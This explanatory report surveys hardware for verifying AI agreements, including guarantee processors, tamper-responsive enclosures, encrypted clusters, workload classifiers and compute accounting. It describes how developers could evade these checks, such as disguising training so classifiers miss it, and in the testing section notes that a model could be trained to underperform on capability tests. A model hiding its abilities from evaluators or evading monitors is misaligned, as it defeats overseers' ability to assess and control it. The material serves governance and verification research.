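| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | The processor and its memory | 3,000 |
| NVLink | The accelerator and other nearby accelerators | 900 |
| PCIe | The accelerator and the rest of the server, including the wider network | 128 |

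The closer the interlock is to the processor, the more it sees and the faster it must work. Unlike a passive sensor, an interlock that falls behind delays the accelerator. Designers may also have to upgrade it whenever the connections get faster. To reduce the burden, they could leave encryption to other hardware and have the interlock only read the data passing through a buffer.

### Four places for the device

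The guarantee processor could go on the accelerator's die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. There it would have direct access to the chip's state, and an attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the silicon. NVIDIA reportedly already puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its GPUs, including one with access to everything in the GPU. Repurposing them would require NVIDIA's help, and outsiders would have trouble auditing them because the design is proprietary. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a separate block with a public design on the die. Dalrymple also expects future chips to carry the processor on the accelerator's die, and says the original concept used a separate die because it started from an existing NVIDIA chip.

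The verification processor could also sit in high-bandwidth memory. This memory holds the weights during training, so a processor there could take snapshots and recheck random calculations. Every leading accelerator uses this kind of memory, and only a few companies can make it, so one design might serve many chips. But memory chips have had little or no programmable computing ability, though Samsung and SK Hynix have been trying to add some.

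The network interface controller (NIC) connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern NICs already have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data-centre operators can also replace them with another company's product, as Amazon does. Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising place for an outside project to start, though large cloud companies have built their own network systems around their existing cards and might find them expensive to replace.

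A server management module would be the easiest to replace. It monitors the server and handles some security tasks, and it already has information such as power use. Accelerator performance depends less on this module, so operators could modify it with less disruption. But the main data path bypasses it, so the owner could more easily feed it false readings, and it couldn't act as an interlock.

The first two options require manufacturers to integrate the hardware into new chips, which takes years. The NIC and the management module allow retrofitting. An attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to separate from the accelerator, so it needs a casing that holds the two together. The supply chain also needs extra protection, because someone could divert accelerators before the part is installed.

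A more basic limitation is that a NIC carries only the traffic that leaves a group of connected chips. NVIDIA's NVL72 system connects 72 Blackwell chips through NVLink, so traffic among them doesn't pass through a NIC. Even at the round H100 speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is slower than a Blackwell chip, 72 chips could perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days without sending intermediate results through a NIC. That is twice the computation used to train GPT-3 but far below 10²⁶ FLOP. A NIC might therefore be adequate for a rule about the largest runs, which have to combine many such groups, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about models the size of GPT-3.

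*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* finds the same trade-off for network taps, which copy passing data. It describes taps on memory or on the links between chips as very difficult to add. Taps on the connections between servers would be easier, because those connections are slower and more modular, and more of their specifications are open.

Besides the NIC, an NVL72 has separate networks that connect it to the internet and stored data, and to the tools that manage the hardware. Unless all of these connections pass through an interlock, the owner could bring in a half-trained model without a record of where it came from.

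The verifier could instead monitor the boundary of the whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all data entering or leaving. The developer would keep the original data, and an auditor could later ask the developer to account for any of the hashes. Optical splitters would let the two sides check each other's equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor they both trust.

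This boundary would cover a very large data centre without a device on each accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues intend it to stop anyone from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the building. It would not directly reveal a forbidden training run inside. An interlock on each accelerator could reveal one, which matters if an agreement forbids the training itself.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

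A large model trains on thousands of accelerators at once, so their guarantee processors have to recognise one another. Otherwise, the owner could connect an unmonitored chip or change the data on its way between two monitored ones. Petrie and Aarne describe a seven-step procedure for setting up the connections:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using each device's unique identity.
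2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which also approves the connections and may limit their speed or duration, or look them up in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the copies.
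6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its private key, and may check that the connection has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data, and the accelerators can start work.

The procedure uses two kinds of encryption. Public-key encryption lets two parties that share no secret exchange a session key safely, but it is too slow for the main flow of data. Encryption with the session key is faster, so both parties use that key for the data.

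Once the cluster is running, a chip without the session key cannot read the traffic or add convincing data of its own. The devices can therefore limit the number of accelerators in a cluster, or attach trustworthy records to the data they exchange. The choice in step 3 determines who else learns about the cluster. If it is an outside authority, states could require every large cluster to register before it starts. A table on the device would keep the arrangement private.

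Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. This saves work, but anyone who breaks into one device gets the key of every device that sends data to it, and could read their messages or impersonate them. As a partial remedy, senders could occasionally sign a summary of their recent traffic with their private keys, which they never share. Some network switches add up results from several accelerators in transit. They can't do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors too.

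### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 that encrypts data with AES-256, a common standard. AES-256 puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second, so encryption takes up a share of

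bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

of its computing power. For the 900 gigabytes per second that pass over NVLink, this comes to about 3%. Encrypting all traffic to and from memory would take about 11%, while PCIe traffic would take only 0.5%. (Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory speed by mistake, but 128 gigabytes per second gives the result they state.)

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better. Such circuits can also prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, so the delay could be very small. Only data that leaves the secure enclosure needs encryption, so the differences between the three figures are still a good reason to keep memory inside it, as Petrie and colleagues propose. A larger enclosure around a whole NVLink group would also avoid the 3%.

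If even this requires too many resources, the devices could authenticate a random sample of the data. If they check one block in 100, someone who alters 100 blocks has a 37% chance of escaping every check (0.99¹⁰⁰), and someone who alters 500 has less than a 1% chance. But the data would travel unencrypted, so anyone with access to the cables could copy the model.

The H100 can encrypt PCIe traffic for a single GPU, with some extra delay. But *AViD Workshop 2026 (2026)*, a summary of a research meeting that May, reported that confidential computing was still typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training.

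### The secure enclosure

Encryption protects data between devices, and the secure enclosure protects the devices themselves. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone opened it, so seals and round-the-clock cameras, both already used to monitor nuclear materials, might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras in data centres to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying chips.

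A tamper-responsive enclosure must act during a break-in. In one design, a mesh of fine wires runs through the walls, and sensors detect any change in its electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and, if it enforces rules, permanently disables the accelerator. It could do this by releasing stored charge into the chip, which would work as a retrofit, or by permanently changing thousands of tiny switches that the manufacturer built into the silicon.

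The enclosure can also produce the key. A physically unclonable function derives a secret number from small irregularities in a material, such as the mesh in the walls. Damage to the mesh changes the number, so the device can no longer sign statements or decrypt its data. This method doesn't need a battery, but calculating the number may take seconds. Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors, which respond in milliseconds.

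Tamper evidence is enough for verification if inspectors visit. Enforcement against an openly defiant developer requires a device that disables the accelerator. To protect secrets such as weights, the device must erase its keys as soon as it detects tampering. It should also alert others so that nobody trusts that accelerator again.

A tamper response that can destroy the chip is risky because a false alarm would destroy the owner's expensive accelerator. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

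### Heat and repairs

The enclosure must let heat escape without leaving openings that tools can fit through. One NVIDIA Blackwell B200 chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own liquid in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop outside.

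Every repair that opens an enclosure gives the owner a chance to tamper. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If one interruption in ten required opening an enclosure, an enclosure with a single accelerator would need opening about once in 50 years. An enclosure with 72 accelerators would need opening about 1.4 times a year, and each repair would expose all 72.

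Enclosures the size of a server tray or rack are probably quicker to develop than smaller ones, because they can follow standard dimensions and needn't fit closely around a particular chip. The operator could avoid repairs by putting spare accelerators inside and leaving broken ones in place. This should work fairly well in an NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches. It is harder with Google's TPUs, which are connected in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

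### Could an enclosure keep out a state?

The best evidence that it could comes from much smaller devices. Companies have long sold tamper-responsive enclosures for the processors that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the main American standard, though none of them has to cool a 1,200-watt chip. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how these products would fare against a government.

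Dalrymple is fairly optimistic about physical security. He argues that information can leave an enclosed space only through its surface, so engineers should be able to list all the ways out and block or mask each one. But he considers it less certain than software security, where he thinks defenders can win outright. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find it hard to estimate what an attack would cost per device.

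The cost per device matters because some violations require breaking into far more devices than others. Suppose a state could defeat an enclosure for $1 million. It would pay that to steal the weights of a leading model, since breaking into one device might be enough. To remove a training limit from all 20,000 chips in the opening example, it would have to pay $20 billion, unless the work became cheaper with practice. The same enclosure could therefore be good enough to enforce a training limit but useless for protecting a model's weights.

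## How can the same device check many different claims?

If the enclosure stays secure, the guarantee processor has a reliable record of its accelerator's work. In the flexHEG design, the processor uses this record to answer questions in two stages. It first signs a receipt for each piece of work, whatever the rules are. Different programs then combine the same receipts to answer different questions.

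### From receipts to answers

Suppose devices A, B and C each do part of a training run. Each device signs a receipt that gives the number of FLOP it performed and the hashes of the data it received and passed on. As Petrie and colleagues describe it, a program could add the three totals, sign a receipt for the sum, compare the sum with an agreed limit and sign a final statement that training the model took less computation than the limit. The verifier receives only the final statement.

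Other programs could put the same kind of receipts to other uses:

| Question | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Did the developer use only approved training data? | Compares the hashes of the data with the hashes of audited datasets |
| Did the developer train the model by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning)? | Searches the receipts for the pattern of operations that this method needs |
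| Is the model in use the one that passed a safety test? | Compares the weights' hash in the inference receipts with the hash in the test's receipt |
| Did these chips do any AI work last month? | Checks that other work and idle time account for all of the chips' capacity |

Petrie and colleagues call these rough sketches and are not confident that all of them would be practical.

A program can use only what the receipts contain. If the receipts leave out the hashes of the training data, no later program can work out which data the developer used. The designers therefore have to include more in the receipts than the first agreement needs, without knowing which details will matter later.

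Some questions, such as whether a model is safe, are too vague for any program to answer. For these, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier could send someone to read the detailed receipts in a supervised room and take away only what they remember. An AI system might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than the developer intends. Suppose a model took between zero and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the verifier can ask whether the total was above any limit it chooses. Each answer can halve the range, so ten answers would narrow it to a range about 10²³ FLOP wide. A device that accepts many programs therefore needs to limit the questions as well as the length of the answers.

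The developer might also withhold an incriminating receipt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each chip could keep a secure count of the signed records it has produced, so that the verifier would notice if one was missing.

### Four ways to establish what ran

A signed receipt is useful only if the device knows what its accelerator was doing. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to find out:

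| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What the developer must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | Hashed snapshots of memory and, at the audit, the full snapshots, code and data | An auditor's judgement | Very little, but it must keep full records |
| Automatic classification | Measurements such as power use, memory use and network traffic | The probable type of work | Nothing |
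| Declared compute graph | The developer's description of each operation | A checked record that other programs can analyse | It must declare its operations, perhaps with automatic tools |
| Restricted framework | Code that uses only approved functions | Work that follows the rules, or settings that are easy to check | It must adapt its code to the framework |

### Logs for auditors

Logging builds on Shavit's hashed snapshots of memory. An auditor who has the full snapshots, code and data can investigate almost any question, including ones nobody had thought of when the device was designed.

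The developer gives up most of its privacy in return. To limit this loss, it could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It could also release them after a delay, when its methods are no longer cutting-edge. Petrie and Aarne warn that skilled engineers might need a lot of time to check that a workload does not hide something forbidden, especially if each developer designs its models differently.

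Auditors can rerun random parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would report only whether the declaration was correct. But the paper warns that in some futures a government might guard information about the work as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

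Matching results alone do not fully verify a claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes two things the auditor must establish. The record must be faithful, meaning that the declared work produces the claimed result. It must also be unique, meaning that nobody could practically have made such a record without doing that work. Without uniqueness, a developer could train a model in a forbidden way and then invent a permitted history that ends with the same weights.

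The auditor can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, so that the developer can't choose them to reach a result it already has. This works less well when a model generates new training data as it learns, because the auditor can't randomise the order of data that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and somebody may find an attack that defeats them.

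### Classifying unmodified work

A classifier would ask far less of the developer. It infers the type of work from measurements, without seeing the code, data or weights.

Rahman and Tajdari carried out one of the largest tests so far, recording 1,404 runs of 162 workloads over about 117 GPU-hours. They tried to disguise the training in 421 of the 867 training runs. On half-minute samples from runs not used to train it, the classifier missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

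The false alarms would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If 20,000 chips were all doing permitted inference and the same error rate applied, the classifier would flag about 612 of them in any half-minute. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but much less if some kinds of permitted work always looked like training.

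Rahman and Tajdari then ran a five-round contest between classifiers and 20 families of disguise. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught every further example. Against families it had not seen, its accuracy averaged 92.2%. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. In the last round, the attacker could study the previous classifier, and the improved classifier caught only 43–87% of the new disguises when it had not been trained on examples of them.

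The last result is probably the most relevant to rival states, since they are unlikely to accept a check whose workings are secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer with a copy of the classifier could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. However, the developer could still be caught years later, because the verifier can keep the old measurements and run a better classifier on them.

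Gargiulo and Kulp tested each of their four disguises on a classifier trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48–88% under the one their power probe had often missed. A test they added raised the last figure to at least 98%, but they designed it for that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. The developer would have to account for that extra time.

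A verifier that trusts neither the accelerator nor the computer that controls it has less information. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signs of activity in how long computations and memory accesses take. These statistical signs can show that a chip is busy, but they do not prove what it is doing.

If a classifier flags honest work, the developer may have to choose between accepting the accusation and revealing what it was doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless workload that the classifier wrongly flags for the same reason. They also suggest having a language model on the developer's premises check the records for more subtly disguised workloads, so that no further information leaves the site.

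Even a perfect classifier couldn't detect whether one training run continued from another, and neither could an electricity meter.

### Declared compute graphs

A compute graph is a record of operations and the data that passes between them. One entry might be "multiply matrices P and Q to get R", and the next "send R to device 7". The developer declares the operations, and the guarantee processor checks that the accelerator performs them. Other programs can then search the graph for whatever an agreement forbids. The graph can stay within the devices, so the verifier sees only the answer.

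The developer could declare the whole graph before running it, which would let the device reject forbidden work in advance. This suits a program that always performs the same steps, but not a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, depending on the text. Rice's theorem also shows that no general method can correctly decide, from code alone, every interesting question about what arbitrary programs will do.

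A dynamic graph avoids both problems because the developer declares each operation as it happens. The device can then analyse what the accelerator did without predicting it. But the device may detect a violation only after the accelerator has done some of the forbidden work.

If the verifier trusts the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor can just read those instructions. Otherwise, it can recompute random parts of the results. Suppose the claim is that the accelerator multiplied two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. The full calculation takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, but a single entry of the answer takes only about 20,000. The guarantee processor could check 100 random entries with about a millionth of the work. If 5% of the entries were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

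Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic graphs with automatic checks the most valuable of these approaches to develop, but they say this approach needs significant research. The device has to read the data before the accelerator overwrites it. Any hidden state inside the accelerator that affects the result would make the check difficult. The language for describing operations must cover new kinds of work and still be simple enough for programs to analyse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts governance mechanisms by feasibility, also concludes that such a system needs more research before it could resist a serious adversary.

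If the research fails, the same guarantee processor and enclosure could still run classifiers.

### How large the record becomes

Accelerators run small programs called kernels, each of which applies an operation to a large block of data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each takes 1 kilobyte to describe. This comes to 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or 1 gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000. With a million accelerators, the graph would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can store it.

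No single device could hold the whole graph for long, but each device could easily hold its own part. At 10 kilobytes per second, 100 days of records would take up about 86 gigabytes. The devices would then have to analyse the graph together, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the weights, and exchange short summaries.

These figures depend heavily on how many kernels run per second. If an accelerator ran 1,000 per second, the record of the same 100 days would take up 8.6 terabytes on each device, and the designers would need to compress the record or summarise it much sooner.

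### When honest results do not match

Recomputation is harder in practice because computers round their results. A computer that keeps only four digits gets 0.1 from (1000 − 1000) + 0.1, but 0 from (0.1 + 1000) − 1000, because it rounds 1000.1 to 1000. Accelerators add numbers in different orders depending on their design and how busy they are, so two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different answers even when nobody cheats. The checker has to tolerate these differences without letting anyone use them to hide cheating.

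Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested one solution for inference. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier generate the random numbers from the same starting value, or seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier runs the provider's text through its own copy of the model and computes

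δ = (score of the verifier's token) − (score of the provider's token)

where both scores include the random numbers. If the tokens match, δ is zero. A small positive value may come from rounding, but repeated large values suggest that the provider ran something else.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect when a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to four bits each, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make it worse. With 300 tokens, the scores separated the compressed model from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. (The AUC is the chance that a random sample from the compressed model scores worse than a random one from the original.) When the original model's results came from two types of GPU, small changes in the settings of one model became harder to detect.

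Comparing the model's internal calculations reached the same accuracy with only two tokens. But a match shows only that the calculations fit the text, so a dishonest provider could still pass by generating the text some other way and running it through the model afterwards.

The verifier can process a finished text three to five times as fast as the provider can generate it, because the verifier handles many tokens at once. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its details, are far slower. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

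These results support recomputation, but they concern inference with a model the verifier can run. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can build up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in some training experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

### Restricted frameworks

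A framework is a software library that gives developers ready-made functions for building and training models. If the accelerator accepts only code from an approved framework, the framework's designers can leave out functions that would break a rule. They can also require developers to enter details such as the number of layers, which makes the model's size trivial to check. The developer's settings and data can stay on the device.

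This approach should cause few false alarms, since forbidden work never starts. But the developer has to adapt its code, and may have to wait for the framework to support a new training method. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, which many AI developers already use. They warn that parts of it were not written with security in mind, so an attacker may find a way around the restrictions.

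A restricted framework would also be less general than a compute graph, which describes basic mathematical operations that many kinds of work share. The framework could enforce many rules about today's neural networks, but weather forecasting or chemistry would need different functions, and somebody would have to write and check them.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Counting FLOPs requires much less information than the full graph, but more than a single running total per device. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The final result took 3,000 operations. With only running totals, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

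Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate count for every source:

1. Each accelerator restarts, which clears its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its whole list of sessions and counts.
4. Whenever it receives data, it adds any new sessions to its own list. If a session is already on the list, it keeps the higher count.

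In the example, B returns the list "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". A already has 2,000 next to its own session, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets 3,000. In general, if two lists give counts L₁(s) and L₂(s) for session s, the combined total is

Σₛ max(L₁(s), L₂(s))

with a count of zero for any session missing from a list.

Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a list of a million sources takes up only about 30 megabytes. The devices can update the list as they work and don't need to reconstruct the run afterwards. If one device fails, the others still have its latest count from any work they received.

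A device that sends data in a long stream could keep computing after it has sent its list, and the extra computation could affect the end of the stream. To prevent this, the device reports in advance how many more operations it may perform, and the interlock stops the stream if the accelerator exceeds that number. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the stream ends.

The total includes all work that could have influenced a result, so it may be higher than the work that actually did. If a chip answers users' questions for a week and then joins a training run without restarting, the week's work counts towards the new model. Honest developers can avoid this by restarting their chips between projects. The total can also be too low, because it leaves out work on devices that never send anything. For example, failed attempts to generate training examples don't count unless the device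 later sends a useful result.

When the developer exports a model, the device attaches a signed copy of the list. In the opening example, a second run that started from the first run's model would inherit that model's list, so the developer couldn't present the two runs as separate.

### Data from outside

The developer could try to hide the connection by removing the signed list and feeding the first model back in as ordinary "training data". The devices therefore have to treat data without a receipt as untrusted. Petrie and Aarne propose three ways to handle such data.

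An auditor can inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking its sources, and sign its hash. The interlock can then confirm that the incoming data matches the signed hash. If the developer doesn't want to show the data to anyone, it can register the hash with an auditor or on a public blockchain, and the device can accept the data once the registration is old enough. The device can also let in small amounts of unexplained data immediately, as long as it keeps a running total.

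The length of the delay depends on what it has to prevent. Accelerators that share a training run exchange results constantly, so a delay of a few seconds could be enough to stop someone from secretly joining two clusters. A delay that short would not stop the developer from doing one run after another. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay of about three months to prevent that.

The paper gives the example of a device that stops every run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs, which the paper says would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine three-month delays between them, or 27 months in total, and the runs themselves also take time. The 20,000 chips in the opening example would need about 58 days per run at full speed, so the project would take about 46 months. With ten times as many chips, it would take about 29 months, almost all of it waiting.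 The delay therefore matters most to the developers with the most chips.

Honest developers would sometimes have to wait too, because they might want to train on recent news or users' latest conversations. To avoid the delay, they would need either an auditor or a generous allowance for unexplained data. But the allowance has to be small compared with the size of a model. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 1 gigabyte per day, bringing in the weights would take 810 days, or about 200 if the developer compressed each weight to half a byte. At 100 gigabytes per day, it would take between two and eight days, so the three-month delay would achieve very little.

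### Accounting for all the capacity

The list of sessions shows how much computation went into a model the developer presents. To show that it didn't train another model in secret, the developer needs compute accounting.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 30 days they could perform 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's receipts, including those for idle time, account for 2.50 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP is about 3.5% of the total, but nearly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

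If the same gap appears every month, the unexplained computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP in the eleventh month and 10²⁶ FLOP in the 109th. A verifier that accepts a 3.5% gap each month therefore has to add up the gaps, and the acceptable size depends on the rule. This developer's accounts would be good enough for years under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but useless from the first month for checking a ban on models the size of GPT-3.

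This example assumes that the device can measure idle time and time spent waiting for data. A verifier working from outside the chip has a harder task, because useful work can use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of a chip's theoretical speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to estimate how much of the chips' time was spent on the declared work.

The verifier can count the hours that the chips were active and assume that the developer worked efficiently:

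chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work. The 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the run explains about 5.6 million chip-hours, and at 40% it explains about 6.9 million. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest developer reaches only 40%, about 1.4 million hours of real work look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 40% but the developer reaches 50%, the developer gains 1.4 million hours in which it could secretly perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A mistake of ten percentage points is therefore a problem in either direction.

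The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power use and other measurements. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results, so the chip may perform many more operations than the model needs. The parties would have to agree on how much repetition to allow. Kimpson and colleagues found large gaps in power-based estimates, which suggests that this method would be too imprecise for most limits on training size.

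The verifier could also compare each hour's pattern of power use or network traffic with the pattern it expects from the declared work. This avoids converting power into FLOP, but the developer might find a way to do the declared work in less time without changing the pattern.

Cloud companies could use a simpler version for their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate

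FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

for each customer, and compare the result with the hours they billed. A customer that used 1,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation for 30 days would have performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. Customers could split their work among several companies, so the companies would have to share their records. The calculation also can't show whether one job continued from another.

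A developer might report work it never did, for example by declaring the same job several times, and use the time for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests searching for duplicates and examining the code for pointless operations, which it says would probably be harder to find. Random recomputation wouldn't necessarily help, because a stored answer from an earlier job would still be correct. If a guarantee processor counted the accelerator's operations directly, the developer would gain nothing, because it would have to perform the pointless operations and would have no capacity left for secret ones.

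## Which agreements and applications could one device serve?

There are intermediate options between hardware that only proves claims and hardware that can shut down its owner's chips. Petrie and colleagues distinguish four kinds of guarantee: verification, binding commitments, rulesets and discretionary mechanisms. Each gives other people more power over the chips' owner than the one before.

### Four kinds of guarantee

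With verification, the owner can run anything and decides what to prove. The device needs only signed records and a tamper-evident casing. If the owner refuses to prove anything, others have to respond in other ways, such as refusing to sell the owner more chips.

A binding commitment lets an owner choose a rule and lock its own chips into it for a fixed time. Two rival developers could each promise to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP for six months, and each developer's devices could prove to the other that the promise was in force. Unlike verification, this requires devices that can stop the accelerator, a self-disabling enclosure, and a reliable clock.

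Neither developer would want to lock its chips first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the developers take turns, each committing a small share of its devices at a time. The developers could also promise to renew two months before each six-month period ends, so that one planning to leave would have to give the other developer two months' warning.

With a ruleset, someone other than the owner can set the rules, which are normally the same for everyone. The hardware is much the same as for a binding commitment, but the device must also accept new rules from an outside authority. It has to check automatically that jobs follow the rules, because it can't send every job to an auditor first.

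A discretionary mechanism lets an authority make decisions about particular owners or devices. The main example is offline licensing, in which a device needs a current licence to operate. Requiring renewals is more reliable than sending a "stop" command, because the owner controls the cables and can block the command but can't forge a renewal. If licences last 90 days, an owner that loses the authority's approval can keep operating its devices for at most 90 days.

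A guarantee that gives an authority more power can be easier to build than one that gives it less. Requiring a licence for all work lets the authority shut down a whole data centre, yet it needs only a very simple device. A ruleset that blocks only large training runs gives the authority less power, but the device has to recognise those runs.

### A limit on training compute

To check that no model took more than an agreed number of FLOP to train, verifiers can use the FLOP count attached to each model and compute accounting that covers the rest of the chips' capacity. If the device also enforces the limit, it can block any step that would exceed it. For example, it could stop a developer from merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each if the combined 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is over the limit.

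The limit is weak because it covers only training. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more chips could use its permitted models to search for better algorithms, then train more capable models under the same limit. States could respond by capping the total number of chips, and could verify the cap by tracking the supply chain. They could also limit what models can do, but that would require testing the models.

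### A test that hides both the model and the questions

Developers don't want to hand over their weights for testing. Evaluators don't want to hand over their questions, because a developer could train its model to hide a dangerous ability on those questions. A device could protect both:

1. The two sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may report.
2. The device attests that it is running this program.
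3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only the device can read them.
4. The device runs the test and signs the score, together with a hash of the weights.

The report must be short, because a malicious test could hide part of the model there. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information. The largest Llama 3 model takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, so stealing it through such scores would take about 650 billion tests.

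Petrie and colleagues say that developers have already built a prototype with existing confidential computing. A few trusted devices would be enough for such tests.

A score shows only how a model behaved on the test, and the model may be capable of more. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from preparing the model for them, but the developer could still train it to do badly on anything that resembles a test of, for example, hacking. Training records might reveal this, but Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to check them without giving up privacy. A program must also be able to mark the test.

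A developer could also submit a weaker model than its best one. Aarne and Petrie reply that companies may not want to spend huge sums on models they can never release, so testing the released models might be enough. This argument seems less convincing for governments, or for companies that use their best models internally.

### Deployment only with specified safeguards

In what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a model runs only on approved devices and only with certain safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The device that trained the model encrypts the weights for another approved device, which decrypts them only for software that includes the safeguards. The devices' logs can then show that the weights never left the approved group.

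Here the device has to be able to withhold the model, because nobody can take back copied weights, so evidence after the fact isn't enough. It doesn't need to restrict the owner's other work.

The device could let a state share an AI model with a rival. The rival would run the model on its own chips and could ask it anything in private, but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The state that shared the model couldn't withdraw access. Aarne and Petrie suggest such sharing as one way to stop a lead in AI from upsetting the balance of power.

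Controlled deployment depends heavily on the enclosure, since a thief who breaks into one device can steal the model. Safeguards can also fail while the device correctly reports that they are running. If the developer has promised permanent access, it may then be unable to fix the problem. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release.

### Chip location

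The claim is that a chip is in an allowed place. Trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks, collect the evidence. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within about 1,500 km. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to this bound.

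A chip can delay its reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. For example, a landmark in Beijing can't show that a chip is outside China. The verifier therefore has to put landmarks in the permitted countries and require quick replies.

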